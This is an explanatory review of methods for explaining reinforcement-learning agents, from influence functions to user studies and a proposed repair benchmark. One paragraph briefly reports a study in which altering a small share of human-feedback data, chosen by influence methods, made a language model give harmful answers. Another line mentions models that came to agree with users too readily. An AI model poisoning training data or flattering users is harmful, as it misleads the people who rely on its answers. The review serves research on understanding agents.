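An engineer who knows how the robot's network represents cars may still not know why it learned to rate stopping so low. The direct way to test whether one recorded experience was responsible is to train the robot again without it. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang introduced for ordinary prediction models in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If z is one of n experiences, θ the network's parameters, ℓ(z, θ) the error on z and q the output of interest, then removing z changes q by approximately

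(1/n) ∇q · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the error on z changes with the parameters. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average error, which show how quickly the error over all the data rises when the parameters move from their fitted values. Together, they determine how z shifts the parameters, and ∇q converts that shift into a change in the output.

Suppose the robot estimates the value of stopping in front of a car as the average of ten recorded returns, nine collisions at −12 and one escape at 8. The average is −10. With ℓ = ½(θ − y)² for a return y, H is 1, and the approximate change in the estimate from removing the escape is (−10 − 8) / 10 = −1.8. The true change is −2, since the remaining average is −12. The approximation is good here because there is only one parameter. For the Sokoban agent's 1.29 million parameters, H would have about 1.7 trillion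 entries, so researchers have to approximate H as well.

Removing one experience at a time can hide the effect of duplicates. Suppose either of two simulated collisions is enough to teach the robot not to stop on a road, which raises its return by 10. Removing just one changes nothing, so both appear to have no value. Data Shapley values, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, average what an experience adds to every possible subset of the others, just as Shapley values for state features average over which other features are known. Each collision then gets a value of 5. Calculating these values exactly is even less practical than for state features, because it requires training a new agent on every subset.

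Both methods assume a fixed set of data, but many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of recent experiences that they fill themselves. In McGrath and colleagues' study, AlphaZero's buffer held the latest million positions. A newer network took over playing the games every 1,000 training steps, and new games replaced old ones in the buffer. An early game could therefore affect the final network long after it had left the buffer, through the later games it helped bring about.

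The robot in the earlier example got stuck a few times when it turned left early in training and then rarely tried it again. An influence function applied to its buffer might show that deleting those attempts would raise the estimate for "left" slightly. If the robot were actually retrained without them, it would also turn left more often and collect new evidence, which could raise the estimate a lot or lower it again. The influence function leaves this out because it keeps the other experiences fixed.

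Q-learning adds another difficulty, because deleting one experience can change the training targets for the others. Each target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), depends on the network's own estimates.

These problems are smaller in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from existing recordings. Gottesman and colleagues' search for influential experiences also works with recorded data. For an agent that collects its own experiences, the most convincing test is still to repeat the training with and without the experiences in question, several times each because chance also affects the result. For a large network, this may require too much computation.

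Size causes trouble even when the data are fixed. Cheng and colleagues base their poor verdict on influence functions for large language models on three studies, and suggest three possible reasons for the failures:

- the approximation of H⁻¹ becomes too inaccurate at this size;
- fine-tuning may stop before the parameters settle at a minimum, which the formula assumes they have reached;
- a large change in the parameters need not mean a large change in behaviour.

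The second reason may also apply to many game-playing agents, because their data keep changing. But the overall verdict may be too harsh. The title of one of the three studies, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Ruis and colleagues, suggests a positive finding about training data. Cheng's group also describes an attack that used a gradient-based method to find influential examples of human feedback. Altering a small percentage of these was enough to make a language model produce harmful answers, so the method must have found data that affected the model's behavior.

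### Language models as agents

A language model fine-tuned with human feedback fits the formal model of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward usually comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, and it typically arrives only when the answer is complete. It is therefore hard to tell how much each token in a 200-token answer contributed to the reward, which is the same credit assignment problem that arises in other tasks with delayed rewards.

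Some older methods carry over well to language models. An engineer can hide parts of the prompt and see how the answer changes, although the result depends on what replaces the hidden words, as it does with saliency maps. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar technique that hides individual tokens in the training data and measures the effect on the model. Probes and sparse autoencoders need only the model's activations. Looking ahead is easier than with a robot because the next state is the old text plus one token. Anyone who can run the model can generate several continuations from any point without building a simulator.

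Methods that look for critical states work less well on language models. HIGHLIGHTS scores a state's importance by subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which would be wrong at any given position, so nearly every position would look important. Subtracting the second-highest value instead would make too few positions look important, because a synonym is often almost as good as the chosen word. Fine-tuned language models also normally output probabilities rather than Q-values.

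StateMask would have a similar problem, since a random token would damage the text almost anywhere. Lazy-MDPs suggest a better comparison, because any existing policy can serve as their default. An engineer could use the model from before reinforcement learning as the default and look for the tokens where the fine-tuned model departs from it.

Reward decomposition works only if the developers prepare for it, for example by training separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. A single model of overall preference doesn't score these qualities separately. Decision trees can't represent a policy over all possible texts, though a tree might approximate one narrow decision, such as whether the model refuses a request.

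Bringing language models into XRL gives researchers a shared vocabulary for two fields that can learn much from each other. One objection is that a language model acquires most of its abilities from ordinary text before any reward is involved, so explaining why it knows the capital of France has little to do with reinforcement learning. Ruis and colleagues' study concerns this earlier stage, as its title indicates. XRL methods are most relevant to what the rewards changed, such as why a model became more polite or began to agree with its users too readily.

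### Do the taxonomies have room?

A Sokoban agent's plan fits the two-by-two grid as a post hoc, local explanation, and the weights that build such plans fit as a global one. But the plan would share a cell with saliency maps, even though researchers tested the plan by changing it inside the network. Vouros's model inspection problem is a closer match, but it only requires showing what a network contains, while an intervention also tests what those contents do.

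Saulières classifies analyses of DQN agents' internal activations as visual analysis of the policy. The Sokoban plan would fit better among explanations of a sequence, although the sequence hasn't happened yet. His taxonomy could hold such work if he kept its three targets (a policy, a sequence or an action) and added "reading the network's internal state" to the ways of explaining them.

Explanations from training data would require a larger change to Saulières's taxonomy. A list of influential collisions from training can help to explain an action or a policy, but how the agent came to behave as it does is a different question. Milani and colleagues have a category for such explanations, as do Cheng and colleagues, and Rachum and colleagues include learning among their five targets. In Saulières's taxonomy, learning would have to become a fourth target beside policy, sequence and action.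 Otherwise, an engineer who wants to know why a robot never learned to turn left has to look under explanations of its current behaviour.

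## How explanations are tested, and the gaps the surveys report

An engineer who wants to explain the delivery robot can choose among saliency maps, reward bars, clips, trees and several other methods. The choice should depend on whether a method describes the robot accurately and whether people can use its output. Researchers can often test accuracy by calculation, but they usually need to run a study to find out what people can do with an explanation.

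### Deletion tests of fidelity

Researchers commonly test an explanation's fidelity by removing the features, states or training data it marks as important and measuring how much worse the agent performs. Cheng and colleagues also describe the reverse test, in which removing what the explanation marks as unimportant should change performance little.

Suppose the robot earns 8 points per delivery on average, and an explanation marks ten steps as critical. The engineer repeats the delivery many times with random actions in some of the steps:

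| Steps with random actions | Average return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – |
| Ten steps marked as critical | 2 | 6 |
| Ten steps chosen by lot | 7 | 1 |
| Ten steps marked as least important | 7.8 | 0.2 |

Random actions do some harm almost anywhere, so the loss of 6 would mean little without the loss of 1 for comparison. Together, the two losses are good evidence that the marked steps matter. But a crude rule such as "mark every step on a road" might do just as well without examining the robot at all, so it would be sensible to test that rule too.

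Removing a feature is harder than randomising an action, because the network needs a value for every input. Suppose the battery charge was always between 20% and 100% in training and hardly affects what the robot does. To remove the reading, the engineer sets it to 0. The network has never received this value, so its output is unpredictable. The robot stops in the road, and its average return falls from 8 to −5. An explanation that wrongly ranked the battery first would therefore score very well. If the engineer instead fills in the charge from another delivery, the return only falls to 7.9.

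The loss of 13 measures how the robot reacts to a reading that never occurs, but the explanation was about ordinary deliveries. The same problem explains why SARFA could do well when Huber and colleagues blacked out pixels and badly when they replaced them with noise. Replacing the reading with values from other deliveries helps, though it can produce impossible combinations, as with SHAP. The engineer could also train a new robot without the battery reading, but it might learn to compensate, so its performance wouldn't show how the old one used the reading.

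Lost reward can also be the wrong measure. On quiet pavement, the robot's three actions differ by at most 1 point in return. If an explanation correctly names a lamp post as the reason for a left turn, removing the lamp post changes the action but hardly affects the return, so the explanation looks worthless. The change in action probabilities is a better measure for single decisions.

Saulières describes a test by Wäldchen and colleagues that keeps the important features instead of deleting them. An agent plays Connect Four while seeing only the cells that an explanation method marks, and the researchers check whether it still wins. Hidden cells aren't unfamiliar to the agent if it has trained on partly hidden boards. However, the cells most useful for winning aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the original player's move.

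### Stability, computing time and XRL-Bench

A method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar states. Suppose a car moves by a centimetre and the robot's action probabilities stay the same, but the scores for distance and battery change from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.6. An engineer couldn't rely on either pair of scores. Scores can also change by chance, for example when LIME draws different variants of the same state. One can measure stability by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the state, or by repeating the calculation and seeing how much the results vary.

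A stable explanation can still be wrong, as with a map that always marks the centre of the image. And if a robot switches from "forward" to "stop" when a car comes within ten metres, a faithful explanation should also change abruptly at that distance.

How much computing time matters depends on the use. Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps need 256 extra runs of the network per image, or about a quarter of a second if one run takes a millisecond. An engineer studying last week's accident can wait that long, but a robot that acts ten times a second couldn't show its operator a new map for every action.

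XRL-Bench, which Xiong and colleagues published in 2024, is a benchmark for feature importance methods. According to Saulières, it contains a set of environments, implementations of the methods, and metrics such as fidelity, stability and computing time. Researchers can use it to test a new method on the same tasks as competing methods, instead of on tasks they picked themselves.

XRL-Bench is close to the benchmark for explanations of one type that Milani and colleagues called for in 2022. They also wanted environments with a known right answer where possible. For example, a benchmark for decision trees should include tasks that a tree can solve perfectly, so that any failure is clearly the method's fault. And they wanted people to take part in the evaluation, which the metrics Saulières lists do not require. XRL-Bench covers only feature importance, so an engineer can't use it to judge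 whether a saliency map or a set of clips would be more useful.

### Tests with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided tests into three levels, which Saulières also uses to describe how researchers evaluate explanations:

| Level | Who takes part | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A deletion test |
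| Human-grounded | Laypeople | Volunteers predict the robot's next action |
| Application-grounded | Experts in the real task | The company's engineers look for a real fault |

Functionally grounded tests are the cheapest and easiest to repeat, while application-grounded tests come closest to actual use. The studies by Greydanus, Olson, Anderson and their colleagues are human-grounded because their participants were students or other non-experts.

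Tests with people also differ in what participants have to do. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, point out that every kind of test implies a view of what understanding is. Satisfaction ratings imply that people understand an agent if they feel they do, and prediction tests imply that they understand it if they can predict its actions. The paper proposes testing whether someone can repair a broken agent.

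Milani and colleagues consider ratings insufficient because people may believe an explanation is useful when it isn't. They recommend measuring whether people understand an explanation and how much mental effort that takes. An explanation can be understandable but take too much effort to use. An engineer might understand a decision tree with 200 leaves after an hour, but an operator who has to decide within seconds whether to stop a robot couldn't use it.

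### How many papers include these tests

Most papers on XRL methods report no user study:

| Survey | Papers | With a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues, 2022 version | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Milani and colleagues, 2024 version | 74 | 16 | 22% |
| Saulières, 2026 | 238 | 55 | 23% |

The figures for the 2024 version come from *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. Saulières points out that a systematic review by Wells and Bednarz (2021), *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, had already noted the shortage. He also found that only 55 of the 238 papers compare their explanations with those of another XRL method. The two totals are equal, but they don't necessarily refer to the same papers.

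The table can't show whether testing has improved since 2022, because its samples overlap heavily. If all 49 papers in Milani and colleagues' first version were among Saulières's 238, the remaining 189 would include 43 with user studies, which is again 23%. But those 189 include old papers as well as new ones, so that share doesn't describe recent work alone.

The total could therefore hide an improvement. Suppose 138 of Saulières's papers were older and 100 were recent. If 21 of the older ones (15%) and 34 of the recent ones (34%) had user studies, the total would still be 55. The surveys also selected their papers differently. Finding a trend would require counting papers by year of publication, with one definition of a user study. The goal-identification study reports that a small but growing number of papers ask people questions with a right answer, but it gives no figures.

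### The gaps, and what researchers have done about them

Milani and colleagues, Vouros and Saulières all call for more comparisons between methods. XRL-Bench makes some of these comparisons easier. Pierson and colleagues (2024) compared HIGHLIGHTS clips, graphs of the agent's behaviour and combinations of these with saliency maps in one user study. Such work still covers only a few methods at a time, and results from studies that use different games and questions are hard to combine.

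Milani and colleagues and Saulières also report a lack of common metrics. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) responded with *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. As Rachum and colleagues describe it, the paper separates debugging, where developers examine an agent, from teaming, where people work alongside one. For debugging, it proposes five measures. Four test whether people can predict the agent's next action, its goal, its subgoal, and a counterfactual policy (roughly, how it would act if something were different). The fifth measures how long people take.

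These measures apply to any form of explanation. An engineer could show one group of people a saliency map and another a tree, then ask both groups where the robot will go next. In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues recommend this kind of test for comparing explanations that look nothing alike.

The variety of test environments is another problem. Milani and colleagues found everything from toy control tasks to games and real healthcare data, which makes results hard to compare. Researchers may know the right answer for a simple task, but success there is little evidence that a method would work for a robot on a busy street. A good benchmark would probably need both simple and realistic tasks.

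Milani and colleagues also want more explanations specific to reinforcement learning, because so many methods explain only a single action by the present state. Saulières suggests learning from neighbouring fields such as automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions from a description of what each action requires and causes. Sreedharan and colleagues explain a plan by making as few corrections as possible to the user's picture of the situation. If a customer wonders why the robot took a detour, it may be enough to say that the ramp is closed.

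Another field is statistical model checking, which tests by sampling whether a system satisfies a requirement. If the robot never stops on a road in 3,000 independent simulated deliveries, the city official can be 95% confident that it stops on one in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 deliveries, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This estimate applies to the real city only as far as the simulator resembles it. The test doesn't explain the robot's behaviour, but it puts an upper limit on how often the robot stops on a road, which a few clips can't do.

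The shortage of counterfactual explanations, which Saulières takes from a survey by Gajcin and Dusparic, is linked to a third field, algorithmic recourse, which recommends what someone could do to get a different decision from a model. Karimi and colleagues (2021) search for the series of actions that achieves this with the least effort, rather than the smallest change in features. Gajcin and Dusparic have since developed a method for agents in which the counterfactual states can be reached through the agent's own actions. It is the only work Saulières identified as directly inspired by algorithmic recourse, so the gap has narrowed but remains.

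Saulières considers a good user interface as important as a good method, and Vouros suggests building a toolbox. Interactive tools such as ASQ-IT are a step in this direction, but more interaction isn't always better. Rachum and colleagues report a study in which people using ASQ-IT began with fewer correct hypotheses than people who only watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. The ASQ-IT users did better only after they had checked and revised their hypotheses, so a short study could have favoured the clips.

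The last gap is between the people who need explanations and the study participants who test them. Developers, users and regulators each need something different. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of deployed systems by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that engineers debugging their own models were the main users of explanations. Laypeople are easier to recruit, but testing explanations on them may reveal little about what would help these engineers. Milani and colleagues recommend at least taking participants' expertise into account.

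### Identifying an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, from October 2025, puts one of Gyevnar and Towers's proposals into practice. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Because they had chosen the rewards, they knew the right answer to the question "which goal is this agent pursuing?"

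They recruited 100 people online, and each person answered four such questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- Dataset Similarity Explanation, a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training;
- reward forecast, a text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps;
- action description, a sentence about the agent's next action;
- SARFA, a saliency map.

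Guessing would give 25% correct answers.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the video beat guessing for all four goals. The reward forecast did so mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, with 50.5% correct, because that was the only agent with negative rewards. The action description reached 46.5% for the surviving agent, but this overstates how much the description helped, because people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, more than any other goal. Someone who always chose it would get every question about that agent right and all the others wrong.

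People's self-ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their understanding almost equally high with the action description and the video, but gave nearly twice as many correct answers with the video. With the action description, they were "confident" or "very confident" in 55% of their answers, and their "very confident" answers were right less often than guesses would be. An engineer who chose a method by such ratings could easily pick the wrong one.

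The ranking of the methods deserves more caution. The lead author had developed both of the best-scoring ones, and a question about long-term goals favours explanations that show the future. The study also lacked a group that only watched the agent play. The winning explanation was a clip of the agent playing, so its success may show only that people learn more about a goal from watching an agent than from a sentence or a map. Some participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing, which may have lowered all the scores.

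### Explanations without content

If a user study compares an explanation with no explanation, any benefit might come from receiving a message at all, whatever it contains. Medical researchers address this by giving the control group a placebo. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) uses a placebo control with chess puzzles.

Online workers practised two tactics, the fork and the pin, with a computer that recommended moves when they made mistakes. One group saw only the recommendations. Another also saw placebo explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which told them nothing new. The third saw useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All of them then solved test puzzles without help. The score for a puzzle was

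1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds),

so someone who needed two moves and 32 seconds got 1/√64 = 0.125.

| Group | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The placebo group did best during practice but scored significantly lower on the test than the group with useful explanations. Measuring only practice would not have shown this difference. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how much they thought the explanations explained.

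People given placebos were not significantly more satisfied than people given no explanation, so the results don't support Shymanski and colleagues' conclusion that almost any explanation raises satisfaction. The results also don't establish that placebos and useful explanations are equally satisfying, because with only 96 survey responses across the three groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

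The test scores also have problems. The researchers excluded 163 of 371 attempts because they were incomplete, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This rule excludes the people who learned least, as well as some who may not have been trying. The useful explanations were also not significantly better than no explanations. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the interface briefly blurred the rest of the screen whenever an explanation appeared.

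The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the study tests a way of evaluating explanations, not an XRL method. Its main lesson for XRL is the choice of control group. Researchers studying the robot could give the control group the sentence "It went forward because that was the best action". If a saliency map doesn't help people more than this sentence does, there is little reason to show it.

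### Repairing a broken agent

Rachum and colleagues want to measure whether explanations help someone fix a faulty agent. Their proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, would replace the human engineer with a large language model that writes and runs code. Their August 2026 paper contains a design and three hypotheses but no results, and they leave the pilot run to a follow-up paper.

The researchers would first introduce faults into agents on purpose. In one task, a small grid with treasures worth 10 and 1, they would set the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure five steps away is then worth 10 × 0.3⁵ = 0.02 to the agent, less than the 0.3 for a small treasure one step away, so the agent chooses the small one. With the correct factor, the values would be 9.5 and 0.99. Other planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high in a data centre, and traffic lights trained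 on quiet periods but used at rush hour.

The language model would receive the code, the broken agent and one explanation method, which it could use repeatedly to check its ideas. It could also retrain the agent before submitting a repair. If P is the agent's performance, the score is

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_original − P_broken),

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose the original robot earned 10 points, the broken one earns 2 and the repaired one earns 8. The score is 6/8 = 0.75. If the model reaches 0.5 without any explanation method, the method has added 0.25.

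A misleading explanation could also make the robot perform worse. If the "repaired" robot earned 0, the score would be −0.25 before the cut-off. Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to do such harm for at least one fault, so they also plan to report scores without the cut-off. They expect different methods to help with different faults. A further control, in which the model reads a description of the fault, would show how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

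The comparison with no explanation is essential. Rachum and colleagues cite ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark in which a language model used explanations to predict another model's behaviour, and none of the explanation methods beat having no explanation. EvalXRL might get a similar result simply because its faults are easy to find without help. A good programmer might notice the discount factor of 0.3 by reading the training code, and if the model already scores 0.95 without an explanation, even a perfect one can add only 0.05. The benchmark therefore needs faults that are hard to find in the code, and these will become harder to create as language models improve.

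A language model also processes explanations differently from a person. It may handle a long table of numbers easily but interpret a video poorly. Rachum and colleagues propose interviewing about 12 people who know software engineering to check whether their judgements match the model's. Until then, they would use EvalXRL only to filter out methods that don't help the model, assuming that these are unlikely to help an engineer. That assumption is doubtful for clips and saliency maps, which researchers designed for people to view.

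Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that repair is only one use for explanations, and that a method might help with it without giving anyone a better understanding of the agent. A method could get the highest score in EvalXRL and still not help the city official, who won't be repairing the robot, decide whether to allow a hundred such robots on the streets.
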